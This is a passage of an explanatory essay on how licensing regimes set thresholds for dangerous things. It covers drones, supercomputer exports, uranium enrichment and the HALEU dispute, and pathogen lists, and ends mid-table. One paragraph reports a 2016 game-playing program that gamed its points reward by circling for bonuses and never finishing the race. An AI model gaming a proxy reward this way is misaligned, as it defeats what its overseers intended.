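# How Licensing Regimes Set Thresholds for Dangerous Capabilities: Nuclear Materials, Select Agents, Firearms and Advanced AI

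## What a licensing threshold is and what it has to decide

A licensing threshold is the point at which government control over a dangerous thing begins. Uranium can fuel both power stations and bombs, and laboratories keep live anthrax bacteria to develop treatments for anthrax. Policy writers call such things dual-use, meaning that they have both legitimate and seriously harmful uses. A government that wants to keep the legitimate uses cannot ban these things outright, and no inspectorate could monitor everyone who holds even a trace of them. So the law sets a threshold, such as a certain quantity of uranium or length of gun barrel. In the 2020s, legislators and officials began to set similar thresholds for advanced artificial intelligence (AI).

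### Licences, registration and bans

A ban forbids an activity to everyone, but it can still have a threshold. US law, for example, caps lead at 100 parts per million in the accessible parts of products for children aged 12 and under. This example comes from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which experts wrote at the request of the state's governor.

A licence also starts from a prohibition, but an authority can lift it for a particular applicant. The Regulatory Review's *The Role of Permits in the Regulatory State* describes permits as allowing businesses to do what the law otherwise prohibits. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, points out that licensing works before an activity starts, whereas inspection and enforcement usually come later. Acting early lets an authority reduce a risk at the outset, though the OECD adds that the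 economic and social costs of licensing can be significant.

Registration leaves the activity legal but requires people to tell an authority what they hold or do. In practice the categories overlap. The legal scholars Biber and Ruhl (2016) quote the Administrative Procedure Act, which governs how US federal agencies make rules and decisions, and which defines "license" to include registrations and even statutory exemptions. A scheme's name is therefore a poor guide to its strictness. It is more useful to ask whether an official can refuse permission.

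### An everyday example

The British rules for small drones contain most of the parts a threshold can have. The UK Civil Aviation Authority's *Getting what you need to fly legally* lists two IDs that a person may need before flying outdoors: a Flyer ID, which requires passing a theory test, and an Operator ID, which the drone's owner gets by registering.

| Weight of the drone | Flyer ID (test) | Operator ID (registration) |
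|---|---|---|
| Under 100 g | Recommended | Optional |
| 100 g to under 250 g, no camera | Required | Optional |
| 100 g to under 250 g, with camera | Required | Required |
| 250 g to under 25 kg | Required | Required |

A drone of 25 kg or more needs authorisation from the regulator.

The trigger is the property that determines whether a rule applies. Here it is weight and, for lighter drones, the presence of a camera. The thresholds are the values at which duties begin or change, which here are 100 grams, 250 grams and 25 kilograms. They divide drones into tiers, each with its own duties. Drones under 100 grams are exempt from both IDs, though their pilots must still follow the safety rules. The Operator ID is a registration duty. The authorisation for heavy drones is a full licence, and the Flyer ID is a light form of licence, since pilots must pass the test to get one.

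Weight is also a proxy, an easily measured property that lawmakers use in place of the danger itself. They worry that a drone will fall on someone's head or strike an aircraft. Anyone can weigh a drone on a kitchen scale, but inspecting it in a shop won't show whether it will do either.

### The choices behind a number

Regulators seldom document how they chose such a threshold as well as the US Federal Aviation Administration did in *Registration and Marking Requirements for Small Unmanned Aircraft* (2015). In that rule, the agency first set a weight above which owners had to register their drones.

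The agency had to decide what to measure. Members of the public and a task force that advised the agency considered speed, payload, cameras, satellite navigation, autonomous flight and the ability to fly out of the operator's sight. One commenter objected that the same airframe performs differently with a new battery, motor or propeller, so a trigger based on performance would raise the question of whether owners had to register again after every change. The task force chose weight alone because owners would easily understand it and be more likely to comply. The agency agreed. It thought combining weight with other factors would cause confusion, and it worried that exemptions tied to altitude or speed could stifle innovation.

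It also matters when a property can be measured, which *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* calls "determination time". The European Union's Digital Services Act places extra duties on online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, a figure that nobody can know until a platform is running. A threshold of this kind can trigger duties on a running service, but not duties that have to take effect before launch.

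Commenters proposed weight cut-offs from 60 grams to 150 pounds (68 kilograms). To choose one, the task force calculated how much energy a drone would carry after falling 500 feet and compared this with research on how hard falling debris must hit to kill. It then estimated how often small drones fail, how densely people stand in a crowded city and how many of them would have no cover. For drones of 250 grams or less, it estimated the likelihood of a death on the ground at 4.7 × 10⁻⁸ per flight hour, or less than one death for every 20 million hours of flight. The task force noted that commercial air transport works to a risk of about 10⁻⁹, so in choosing 250 grams it also judged that a risk nearly fifty times higher was tolerable for small drones.

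The result was less exact than it looks. Some members pointed out that the industry was young and offered little experience on which to base the assumptions. The estimate also left out collisions with aircraft, for lack of data, although reports of drones near airports and passenger planes were among the agency's main reasons for acting. But the reasoning was stated step by step, so someone could redo the calculation when better data arrived.

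Regulators must also define what counts toward a threshold. The American rule used weight at take-off, including everything on board or attached, so a 240-gram drone with a 20-gram camera clipped on was over the limit. Otherwise, an owner could have met the limit by removing parts before weighing the drone.

The right threshold also depends on the duties it triggers. The task force agreed on 250 grams only for registration, which cost five dollars, and its members asked the agency not to reuse the figure as a basis for restrictions on flying. A misplaced threshold does little harm when the consequence is a short online form, but it could be serious if the consequence were a prohibition.

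Finally, someone must have the power to change the threshold. The Federal Aviation Administration acted alone. It invoked an exception for "good cause" to skip the usual round of public comment on a proposed rule, published the rule on 16 December 2015 and put it into effect five days later. The UK Civil Aviation Authority can only recommend changes. Its *Review of UK Unmanned Aircraft Systems (UAS) Regulations* (2025) explains that the Department for Transport decides whether to adopt a change and makes it by statutory instrument, a form of law that ministers issue under powers from Parliament. The authority opened its consultation in November 2023, and the new thresholds took effect in January 2026.

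### Rules, standards and the case for proxies

Before that change, British law exempted "toy" drones from registration and the test. Lawyers call "toy" a standard, a general description whose meaning someone has to work out case by case. "Under 100 grams" is a rule, whose content the lawmaker has settled beforehand. Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, compares the costs of the two. Rules typically cost more to create, because somebody must do the research first. Standards tend to cost more afterwards, both for the people who must guess what they mean and for the courts that apply them. A rule is therefore the better choice where very many people face the same question, as drone owners do. Kaplow adds that people are more likely to act in line with the law when they can find out at little cost what it requires.

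The UK Civil Aviation Authority reasoned similarly when it proposed replacing the criteria for "toy" drones with a weight threshold, because it held that the criteria confused both users and enforcement bodies. Of the responses to the proposal, 74.9 per cent were negative and 20.0 per cent positive, with many objectors calling it disproportionate. Model aircraft flyers submitted more than three-quarters of the online responses to the consultation, so the figures reflect their views more than the general public's. The authority kept the weight rule but set the threshold at 100 grams, the top of its proposed range. At the same time, the threshold for the theory test fell from 250 to 100 grams, and the authority's *Regulator calls on new and existing drone users to learn new rules* estimates that this could affect up to 500,000 flyers.

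Any rule built on a proxy will produce errors. It is over-inclusive when it covers conduct that its purpose gives no reason to cover, and under-inclusive when it misses conduct that it ought to cover. A speed limit of 55 miles per hour is both, because some driving above 55 is safe and some driving below it is dangerous, but it is far easier to obey and enforce than a rule to "drive safely". *The Governance Misspecification Problem*, a paper from the Institute for Law and AI, uses this example from the legal philosopher Frederick Schauer to argue that a simple rule is often worth its errors.

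Proxies also reduce the need to trust the regulated party. An outsider can check a weight or a barrel length, but not an owner's private opinion that a drone is harmless. If only the regulated party can tell whether a rule applies to it, it may conclude that the rule does not. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* cites an earlier AI policy in New York as a warning that rules which leave this decision to companies may have little effect.

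### When a proxy stops working

Errors of this kind may be tolerable when a law passes but not ten years later. *The Governance Misspecification Problem* uses the term "governance misspecification" for cases where a legal rule relies unsuccessfully on proxy terms or metrics. The term comes from AI safety research. In 2016, researchers at OpenAI trained a program to play a boat-racing game and rewarded it for points as a proxy for winning, expecting it to collect them by racing. It scored higher by circling one spot and repeatedly hitting the same bonus targets, and it never finished the course.

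The article's closest legal parallel is the American control of supercomputer exports. In the 1990s the US government wanted to keep powerful computers from countries that might use them to design missiles and nuclear weapons. It defined a supercomputer by speed, in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS), and in 1991 the threshold was 195. Commercial machines made outside the United States grew faster every year, so American firms lost sales because of controls that did less and less to keep powerful computers from anyone. The Clinton administration raised the threshold to 1,500 MTOPS in 1994, to 7,000 in 1996 and to 12,300 in 1999. After three more increases in 2000, it reached 85,000, more than 400 times the 1991 threshold.

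By then the main problem was that the limit applied to the speed of a single machine, which changing the number could not fix. In the late 1990s it became possible to link many ordinary computers into clusters that outperformed most supercomputers, even if every machine in the cluster was below the limit. The government still kept MTOPS until 2006, when it switched to a different measure of performance. According to *The Governance Misspecification Problem*, the controls were badly misspecified for nearly seven years.

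A regime may be able to update a threshold's value but not replace its trigger. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* advises lawmakers to provide for both. It is harder to say how often proxies fail, because the cases in *The Governance Misspecification Problem* are all failures, chosen to show how a rule breaks down. The older licensing regimes are useful partly because they have run long enough to include successes as well.

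### Three older regimes

Control of nuclear materials began as a state monopoly. The US Congress passed the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 a year after the atomic bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. The act made fissionable material government property and put a civilian body, the Atomic Energy Commission, in charge of it. In December 1953 President Eisenhower proposed sharing peaceful nuclear technology with other countries in his "Atoms for Peace" speech to the United Nations. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 then allowed private companies to build and run reactors under licence. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has issued those licences since 1975. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, checks that states do not divert civilian material to weapons. The best-known threshold in this field is 20 per cent enrichment, which means that 20 per cent of the uranium atoms are the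 isotope uranium-235.

The American regime for dangerous pathogens and toxins is half a century younger. In 1995 a man in Ohio obtained plague bacteria by post from a commercial supplier. No law prohibited him from possessing them, so prosecutors charged him with fraud. The Antiterrorism and Effective Death Penalty Act of 1996 required the health department to list the most dangerous agents and regulate their transfer between laboratories, but it did not regulate possession alone. In the autumn of 2001 letters containing anthrax spores killed five people. Congress responded that year with the USA PATRIOT Act, which barred certain groups of people from possessing listed agents, and then with the Public Health Security and Bioterrorism Preparedness and Response Act of 2002, which extended control to possession and use. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and the Department of Agriculture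 run the resulting Federal Select Agent Program. A select agent is a pathogen or toxin on the program's list, which officials compile by assessing each candidate against set criteria. Laboratories must register, and the government can refuse them, so registration works as a licence.

Firearms control is the oldest of the three. The National Firearms Act of 1934 followed the gang violence of the Prohibition years, including the St Valentine's Day massacre of 1929. Congress used its power to tax to put a 200-dollar charge, a steep sum at the time, on making or transferring machine guns, short-barrelled rifles and shotguns, and silencers, and it required their registration. For some of these, the charge was lower at first or has since changed. The Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives, part of the Justice Department, administers the act today. Whether the act applies to a weapon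 depends on design features such as barrel length, and most ordinary rifles, shotguns and handguns fall outside it.

### Measuring AI

For AI, the counterpart of enrichment or barrel length is usually training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. A modern AI model consists of a very large set of numbers. Developers train it by running examples through it and repeatedly adjusting those numbers until its output improves. Training compute is counted in FLOP, or floating-point operations. A floating-point operation is a single calculation, such as an addition or multiplication, on numbers in the format that computers use for fractions and very large values. The supercomputer controls measured speed, whereas training compute is a running total, like the mileage on a car. A data centre performing 10¹⁹ operations a second would need about 116 days to reach 10²⁶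 FLOP, a 1 followed by 26 zeros. Legal limits lie in this region; the European Union's AI Act uses 10²⁵.

A capability evaluation tests what a model can do. Testers might give it a piece of software and see whether it finds weaknesses that an attacker could exploit. A capability threshold is the level of ability at which stronger safeguards become necessary. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) distinguishes both measures from a risk threshold, which would state how likely and how severe a harm is. Tested ability is a more direct measure of danger than a count of operations, but a developer can estimate training compute before training begins and can test ability only once there is a model.

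## Thresholds calculated from physics: uranium and plutonium

Natural uranium is about 0.7 per cent uranium-235, the isotope that can sustain a chain reaction. Nearly all the rest is uranium-238, which cannot sustain one by itself. Enrichment plants raise the share of uranium-235 to between 3 and 5 per cent for most power stations and typically to above 90 per cent for weapons. No physical boundary separates these two uses, but the amount of uranium needed for a bomb falls as enrichment rises.

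Laboratories can measure enrichment precisely, and physicists can calculate how it changes the amount of material a weapon needs. Enrichment is therefore a closer proxy for danger than the weight of a drone. Low-enriched uranium officially becomes highly enriched uranium (HEU) at 20 per cent. Officials set that threshold partly by calculation, but they also weighed what reactors would cost, how well they would run and how much uranium each country would hold.

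### The Hafstad memorandum

*On the Origins and Significance of the Limit Demarcating Low-Enriched Uranium* (Brown and Glaser, 2016) traces the figure to a 1954 memorandum by Lawrence Hafstad, director of reactor development at the US Atomic Energy Commission. After Eisenhower's "Atoms for Peace" speech, the United States planned to export research reactors, which produce neutrons for experiments and for making medical and scientific isotopes. Officials hoped that countries that bought one would later buy American power stations. In August 1954 a National Security Council directive supported the exports but specified that the fuel should be "of less than weapons grade". Hafstad pointed out that nobody had officially defined weapons grade.

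Higher enrichment allows a research reactor to have a smaller core and supply more neutrons at the same power. According to *NNSA to ask for risk assessment of weapons usability* (2025), published by the International Panel on Fissile Materials (IPFM), a group of independent experts, the incentive was to choose the highest enrichment that would not contribute to the spread of nuclear weapons.

Hafstad put the theoretical minimum for an explosion at about 5 per cent, and that assumed an unlimited amount of material. Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs, had advised that uranium at 10 per cent was unsuitable for any practical weapon. Above 10 per cent, the danger depended on how much of the material a country had. Hafstad therefore proposed to control quantity as well as enrichment:

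| Enrichment of exported uranium | Limit on what one country could hold |
|---|---|
| Up to 10 per cent | None |
| 10 to 20 per cent | A cap that fell as enrichment rose, from 100 kg of uranium at 10 per cent to 31 kg at 20 per cent |
| Above 20 per cent | No exports |

In Brown and Glaser's reconstruction, the principle was that no foreign country should receive enough material for even one small nuclear explosive. Hafstad conceded that a country holding the maximum amount might in theory build one, but he thought it would take "the utmost ingenuity".

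Hafstad considered uranium enriched to 10 per cent safe in any quantity, but he allowed up to 20 per cent because of the reactors. American research reactors ran on uranium enriched to 93 per cent. He estimated that a reactor using 20 per cent fuel would need only about 20 to 25 per cent more uranium-235 than these, which "should not result in large sacrifice in cost or usefulness". Brown and Glaser conclude that officials chose 20 per cent to limit the harm to performance and cost, and added the cap for each country to offset the extra risk. On this reading, 10 per cent had the better basis in physics, and 20 per cent was a compromise that was safe only in combination with the cap.

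### How the cap disappeared

Hafstad's forecast of demand was wrong. He expected most customers to want very low-power reactors or other small research facilities, and thought most of the uranium could be supplied at 10 per cent enrichment or less. He estimated that an initial allocation of 100 kilograms of uranium-235 would supply "three to perhaps fifty" reactors abroad. But American companies sold several much more powerful reactors, modelled on the Material Testing Reactor in Idaho, and many customers preferred fuel at the full 20 per cent. A typical early reactor of this kind held 20 to 30 kilograms of uranium in its core, so one reactor could take up almost all of a country's 31-kilogram cap before its first refuelling, and the spent fuel then stayed on the site. Countries with larger programmes, such as Germany and Japan, would soon have exceeded the cap.

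In 1958 the United States dropped the 20 per cent limit on exports and began shipping weapons-grade uranium. The cap lost its purpose at the same time, because Hafstad's formula would have allowed each country too little weapons-grade uranium to run even one megawatt-range reactor. HEU quickly became the standard fuel for American-supplied research reactors, and operators converted most of the existing ones to it. The United States exported almost 2.7 tonnes of HEU for research reactors in 1967 alone, and almost 18 tonnes in total by 1978.

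IPFM attributes the change to Cold War diplomacy. The United States and the Soviet Union used research reactors to build alliances, and exported reactors with weapons-grade fuel to about forty states that had no nuclear weapons. Hafstad's government had set a limit based on technical advice. It dropped that limit after four years, when customers and allies wanted something else, even though the physics behind his analysis had not changed.

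India's first nuclear test, in 1974, made officials worry about proliferation again. The United States revived the 20 per cent limit for new reactor exports, and in 1978 it started a programme to develop low-enriched fuels that could replace HEU in existing research reactors. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the United States and Russia began a joint effort to convert the reactors they had exported so that they could run on fuel enriched to 19.75 per cent. By 2016 the plan was to end civilian use of HEU worldwide by 2035.

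Nobody revived the cap, and Brown and Glaser found that the 1978 programme did not consider limiting how much uranium of up to 20 per cent a country could have. By then the meaning of the 20 per cent limit had also changed. Hafstad had judged uranium of between 10 and 20 per cent to be safe only in limited amounts, but an international study of the nuclear fuel cycle led by the IAEA reported in 1980 that enrichment of 20 per cent or less was "internationally recognized to be a fully adequate isotopic barrier" to use in weapons. The IAEA classes all uranium below 20 per cent as "indirect use material", which would need further processing, such as more enrichment, before anyone could make an explosive from it.

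### The 10 per cent proposal of 1977

The US government briefly considered a lower figure. In October 1977 the State Department sent its embassies a cable about how effective IAEA inspections should be, proposing that uranium should count as having high fissile content from 10 per cent. The department added that the United States would accept 20 per cent, although it understood that the IAEA had practical problems making distinctions at that value.

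The State Department sent the cable without clearance from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), whose staff disliked much of it. *US Position on IAEA Safeguards Effectiveness Principles* (Shea and Smith, 1978), an internal paper for the NRC's commissioners, set out their objections. The staff noted that the State Department gave no rationale for departing from the 20 per cent threshold in American domestic rules. They argued that, without further information, the United States should advocate 20 per cent abroad as well.

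That argument rested on consistency, and the staff offered no finding that uranium enriched to just below 20 per cent was harmless. The argument fits the IAEA's first safeguards glossary, published in 1980, which defined HEU as uranium enriched to 20 per cent or more.

### Significant quantities

The 1977 cable also contained the quantities that the IAEA uses today. The agency's inspectors compare a country's records of nuclear material with what they find and measure on site. Some discrepancy is inevitable, because material sticks to pipes and instruments are imperfect. The agency therefore has to decide how large a loss its inspections must be able to detect.

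It calls this amount a significant quantity. Moore (2025), in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, cites the definition in the agency's 2022 glossary: the approximate amount of material for which "the possibility of manufacturing a nuclear explosive device cannot be excluded". The main values are:

| Material | One significant quantity |
|---|---|
| Plutonium | 8 kg |
| Uranium-233, an isotope made from thorium | 8 kg |
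| Uranium-235 in HEU | 25 kg |
| Uranium-235 in low-enriched uranium | 75 kg |

Reactors produce plutonium from uranium-238, so a country can obtain plutonium without enriching uranium. The figures for uranium refer only to its uranium-235 content. A country would need 375 kilograms of uranium enriched to just under 20 per cent to hold about 75 kilograms of uranium-235.

The IAEA uses these amounts, together with a target for how quickly inspectors should notice a loss, to decide what kind of inspections each facility needs and how often. The aim is to prevent a state from diverting a significant quantity between visits. A state may own any number of significant quantities provided that it accounts for them, so a significant quantity is not a licensing threshold in the ordinary sense.

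The IAEA's significant quantities include an allowance for material lost during conversion and manufacturing, and they depend on assumptions about who might be building the weapon. The US Department of Energy, working from different assumptions, uses 4 kilograms for plutonium where the IAEA uses 8. Moore rejects the common descriptions of a significant quantity as the amount needed for one bomb or as the minimum amount.

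The numbers also had a less scientific origin than their place in an official glossary suggests. Shea and Smith told the commissioners that the figures in the cable came mainly from the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency. "No formal study or analyses had been conducted" to arrive at them, and nobody had rigorously checked whether they were consistent with one another. For low-enriched uranium, the State Department proposed 75 kilograms but would have accepted 100. NRC staff had suggested a supporting report, but other agencies wanted an American position on record before talks in Europe, and the cable went out two days before those talks began. This history covers only the American proposal, and other governments that advised the IAEA may have done their own calculations.

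The NRC's staff also doubted that inspectors could meet the plutonium goal in any country with a large reprocessing plant, where operators extract tonnes of plutonium from spent fuel. They feared, too, that people would read the goals as a tolerance and conclude that losing 7 kilograms of plutonium did not matter. The cable accepted that current methods could not meet every goal, but it argued against lowering a target merely because nobody could yet reach it. It said targets should show where inspectors needed more money and better technology.

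In 1994 the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, argued that the significant quantities were far too large and that the IAEA should cut them to one-eighth. The IAEA did not change them, and its 2022 glossary still gives 8 kilograms for plutonium.

Moore explains that any cut is difficult because inspections would have to increase roughly in proportion. Halving the value for plutonium to 4 kilograms would require about twice as many inspections, and an eightfold cut roughly eight times as many. Member states pay for these, and Moore describes the agency as chronically underfunded, so a technical correction becomes a political dispute about money. He accepts that keeping the current values may leave what he calls an arguable "hole" in the system, because a state that could make a weapon from less than a significant quantity might divert enough without detection.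 He thinks governments should acknowledge this risk and keep reassessing it.

Hafstad's 1954 cap of 31 kilograms of uranium at 20 per cent enrichment contained 6.2 kilograms of uranium-235. The IAEA's significant quantity for low-enriched uranium is twelve times that amount. Hafstad wanted to limit what a country possessed, while the IAEA wants to detect what goes missing. Even so, a country could now lose several times Hafstad's maximum without reaching the amount that inspectors aim to detect.

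### Security categories and the formula quantity

The IAEA's inspections guard against governments that divert their own material. Theft by criminals or terrorists calls for fences, alarms and armed guards, and regulators decide how much of this a site needs by placing its material in one of three categories. Category I brings the strictest security. Part 73 of the NRC's regulations sets these thresholds for the United States (separate rules deal with nuclear equipment and with radioactive sources):

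| Material | Category I | Category II | Category III |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uranium-235 in HEU | 5,000 g or more | More than 1,000 g | More than 15 g |
| Plutonium or uranium-233 | 2,000 g or more | More than 500 g | More than 15 g |
| Uranium-235 in uranium enriched to between 10 and 20 per cent | Never | 10,000 g or more | More than 1,000 g |
| Uranium-235 in uranium enriched to less than 10 per cent | Never | Never | 10,000 g or more |

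Many sites hold more than one material, so the NRC combines them in a single sum:

*grams of uranium-235 in HEU + 2.5 × (grams of uranium-233 + grams of plutonium)*

If the result is 5,000 or more, the site has a "formula quantity" and falls into Category I. The formula multiplies the amounts of plutonium and uranium-233 by 2.5 because a weapon needs less of them.

Suppose a laboratory holds 2,500 grams of uranium-235 in HEU and 1,200 grams of plutonium. Either alone would be in Category II. Together they come to 2,500 + (2.5 × 1,200) = 5,500, so the laboratory must meet the Category I requirements.

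Uranium enriched to less than 20 per cent does not count towards the sum, so security requirements drop sharply just below that threshold. At exactly 20 per cent, 25 kilograms of uranium contains 5,000 grams of uranium-235 and belongs in Category I. At 19.75 per cent, the same quantity contains about 4,940 grams and belongs in Category III, two tiers lower, although the material is nearly identical. No quantity of uranium below 20 per cent reaches Category I. Two tonnes at 19.75 per cent contains 395 kilograms of uranium-235, 79 times the Category I threshold for HEU, but remains in Category II.

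Kemp, Lyman and colleagues (2024), in *The weapons potential of high-assay low-enriched uranium*, examined the origins of this exemption. In the mid-1960s the Atomic Energy Commission organised a new study as a basis for domestic security and accounting rules. The rules that followed exempted any quantity of uranium enriched to less than 20 per cent, and the NRC adopted the same lower limit for weapons-usable uranium in its physical protection rule of 1979. The reasons for the exemption remain classified, but Kemp and colleagues suggest that it was understandable at the time. Only a few research reactors used uranium enriched to between 10 and 20 per cent, each had little of it, and regulators thought it implausible that thieves would rob several reactors at once. The industry representatives who advised the commission also expected future power stations to run on plutonium, which would have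 made the risk from this uranium seem minor. This did not happen, because uranium turned out to be more plentiful than they had predicted.

### The dispute over HALEU

New reactor designs have removed the condition that made the exemption reasonable. Uranium enriched to between 10 and 20 per cent, now called high-assay low-enriched uranium (HALEU), could now have a mass market. The National Academies' *Merits and Viability of Different Nuclear Fuel Cycles and Technology Options* (2023) noted that most advanced reactor designs would use it. Many designers favour 19.75 per cent, just under the threshold. The GAO, which audits federal programmes for Congress, reports that the Department of Energy has awarded two companies 1.8 billion dollars to build HALEU capacity in the United States. Kemp and colleagues counted more than ten federally funded reactor concepts whose cores would contain from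 several hundred to many thousands of kilograms of HALEU.

A paper in the journal *Science* argued that the practical limit for weapons lies below 20 per cent enrichment, and estimated it at about 12 per cent from unclassified information. If so, one power reactor might contain enough material for a weapon, and a country with a stock of high-assay low-enriched uranium (HALEU) fuel could build a bomb before other governments had time to react. The paper also cited J. Carson Mark, a former head of the theoretical division at Los Alamos, who told Congress in 1984 that uranium was usable in weapons down to 10 per cent enrichment.

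Kemp and colleagues therefore proposed that fuel for power reactors should stay below 10 to 12 per cent. If operators continued to use higher enrichments, they recommended moving any quantity large enough to matter into Category I, where security rules aim to prevent theft rather than only detect it early, as in Category II. They also asked Congress to order a new study by experts from the weapons laboratories. Because the Department of Energy both runs those laboratories and promotes HALEU, they wanted an independent body to review the results.

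The American Nuclear Society (2024), a professional body with more than 10,000 members, replied in an open letter, objecting above all to the United States acting on its own to redefine weapons-usable uranium. Countries had agreed on the existing definitions through the IAEA, and the society thought a separate American threshold would make it harder for the United States and its allies to pursue their shared aims. It also pointed out that research reactors around the world had used HALEU for more than 60 years with no evidence of attempted diversion, and argued that turning reactor fuel into a weapon would be very difficult and, for some types of fuel, impossible.

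The sixty-year safety record comes from research reactors that held small amounts, which Kemp and colleagues agree pose little danger. Their concern is with power reactors that would need hundreds or thousands of kilograms, and the record cannot settle whether those amounts are safe. The society's case for acting through the IAEA is stronger, because HALEU would be exported and a strict American threshold would do little about fuel that other countries made and sold under the old one.

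In *On the practicalities of producing a nuclear weapon using high-assay low-enriched uranium*, Cosgrove and Read (2024) weighed risk against benefit, much as Hafstad had. They disputed the technical basis of the 12 per cent estimate and thought Kemp and colleagues had quoted Mark selectively. In the same testimony, Mark had said that one could imagine weapons use at 10 per cent "on paper" but that the penalties would be "quite tremendous". He had also warned against dividing uranium into black and white categories.

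Kemp and colleagues had written that a lower limit would let many reactor designs proceed "with only modest economic consequences". Cosgrove and Read's most damaging criticism was that this claim came from the proceedings of a workshop on microreactors, a small and unusual part of the industry, and did not apply elsewhere. They argued that a limit of 10 to 12 per cent would make the smaller high-temperature reactors unviable and rule out uranium fuel for fast reactors, which need a higher concentration of fissile material. Developers of fast reactors would have to abandon their designs or turn to plutonium, and Cosgrove and Read doubted that this would reduce the risk of proliferation.

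Outsiders cannot resolve the technical disagreement because the best evidence is secret, but all the parties supported some further evaluation by the government. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Department of Energy responsible for nuclear weapons, responded in January 2025. Its administrator, Jill Hruby, wrote in a letter to *Science* that the agency had regularly evaluated the risks of HALEU but that its reports were largely classified. She wrote that the type of reactor and the enrichment, quantity and form of the fuel all mattered. The agency was also "finalizing plans" to commission a report from the National Academies, which advise the US government on science (NNSA, 2025).

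It is unclear whether that report will be completed. In *Nuclear industry, academics duel over HALEU and weapons*, Maize describes the American nuclear industry as pushing back against a possible study. Hruby's announcement came less than three weeks before a change of administration, and IPFM wrote at the time that the study appeared likely to go ahead. There appears to have been no public news of it since.

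Edwin Lyman, a physicist at the Union of Concerned Scientists who co-wrote the *Science* article, has since proposed a threshold based on quantity that avoids some of the objections. In *Development of a Category I Quantity for High-Assay Low-Enriched Uranium* (2025), he suggests that HALEU containing about 20 kilograms or more of uranium-235 should receive protection similar to that of Category I material. This is four times the Category I threshold for HEU, because HALEU is harder to use in a weapon. The figure is based on publicly available data and computer codes, so a classified review could raise or lower it.

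Such a threshold would leave the 20 per cent definition of HEU in place, so nobody would need to renegotiate it. Developers could keep their designs, although those with large cores would have to pay for much heavier security. The threshold would also restore quantity as the second variable in Hafstad's rule. He had treated uranium enriched to between 10 and 20 per cent as safe up to a certain amount, whereas the present categories set no amount at which it becomes as serious as HEU.

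### The NRC's proposal of 2026

The NRC has considered HALEU security but has not adopted either solution. In June 2026 it proposed a broad revision of its security rules, under a May 2025 executive order directing it to reduce unnecessary burdens and respond to credible risks. NRC (2026) estimates that the whole package, most of which does not concern HALEU, would save industry and the agency $561 million to $1.01 billion over 30 years.

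The NRC's current rules for Category II material date from 1979, and the agency acknowledges that they leave a gap. After the attacks of September 2001, it ordered extra security at fuel facilities with Category I and Category III material. The only sites then licensed for Category II quantities were research reactors and other reactors that did not generate power. The NRC handled these through individual letters and never developed additional measures for the category as a whole. Companies that want to make or use HALEU in bulk would therefore be subject to the general Category II requirements from 1979.

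The proposal would replace many of the detailed requirements with performance objectives. Sites would have to provide "prompt" detection, instead of the "early" detection in the existing objective. They would also have to store the material in a controlled access area, delay any bulk theft and have more than one layer of defence. Each applicant would analyse its own site to show that its measures were adequate, and the Commission could add or remove requirements according to the risk at each facility. Current licensees could keep their existing programmes. In Kaplow's terms, this is a move from a rule towards a standard, and it leaves more of the decision to the review of each licence.

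The agency says the site analysis is meant to prevent theft and diversion, which is closer to the aim of Category I than the old wording was. But in discussing Category II, it mentions no new enrichment threshold and no quantity at which HALEU would move up a tier. The NRC's reviewers might impose stricter conditions on a site with ten tonnes than on one with a hundred kilograms, if they thought them necessary. Kemp and colleagues, and later Lyman, wanted the regulations themselves to require the stricter conditions.

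The public comment period closed on 27 July 2026. Three months later the NRC finalised a different rule, which lets companies support licence applications with test data from government reactor projects. *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK'd* (gHale, 2026) describes that rule as the first major change to the agency's reactor regulations to become final under the executive order, so the security proposal was evidently still pending at the end of October.

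## Thresholds set by expert scoring: pathogens and toxins

Nuclear regulators can base a threshold on enrichment, a single measurable property, but no single measurement shows how dangerous a pathogen is. One bacterium may kill most of the people it infects but respond to common antibiotics, while a milder virus may spread quickly and have no treatment.

The US government therefore controls dangerous pathogens and toxins by name. The controls apply to agents on the select agent list, so a laboratory only has to identify what it holds to know whether it is covered. In Kaplow's terms, the laboratory follows a rule, but the officials who compile the list apply a standard. The Bioterrorism Act of 2002 requires them to list agents with "the potential to pose a severe threat to public health and safety" and leaves them to decide how severe the threat must be.

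### Control by name

The list has three parts. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) is responsible for agents that threaten people, and the Department of Agriculture for those that threaten animals or plants. The two departments share the "overlap" agents, which threaten both people and animals. As of August 2026, the HHS part had 36 entries in the Code of Federal Regulations (*HHS select agents and toxins*), including the Ebola viruses, ricin and the plague bacterium.

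Listing agents by name sets a coarse threshold, because strains of one species can differ greatly in how dangerous they are. The regulations refine it through exclusions. They exclude dead organisms and any agent in its natural environment that nobody has collected or cultivated. A laboratory can also ask HHS to exclude a weakened strain by submitting scientific evidence that it poses no severe threat. If anyone later restores the strain's virulence, the controls apply again.

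Monkeypox virus shows how hard it can be to make a name more precise. The virus has two main variants, or clades, and HHS excluded the milder one from control in 2012. In January 2024 it proposed to go further and rename the entry to cover only the other variant, clade I, but it dropped the proposal that December. The Federal Register's *Possession, Use, and Transfer of Select Agents and Toxins* (2024) explains that diagnostic tests in use during the 2022 outbreak did not identify the clade. The narrower name would have matched the danger better, but many laboratories could not have told whether it applied to them. Under the current entry, a sample of unknown clade remains a select agent until someone shows that it belongs to the excluded variant.

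In *Microbial threat lists*, Casadevall and Relman (2010) pointed out the more basic difficulty that biologists do not agree on what a bacterial species is. Some researchers have questioned whether the anthrax bacterium and its relative *Bacillus cereus* are separate species. Standard tests sometimes fail to tell them apart, and some strains of *B. cereus* cause a disease like anthrax. The select agent list now has its own entry for one form of *B. cereus*.

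### From the statutory criteria to a list

The act requires HHS to consider three specific criteria and any others that it thinks appropriate. In its 2024 review, HHS divided these into fifteen narrower ones:

| Criterion in the act | What HHS assessed |
|---|---|
| Effect on human health | Ability to cause disease; severity of illness; case fatality rate; long-term effects; existing immunity; vulnerability of special populations |
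| Contagiousness and means of transfer to humans | Rate of transmission; how effectively the agent disperses; stability in air |
| Availability and effectiveness of treatments and vaccines | Available treatment |
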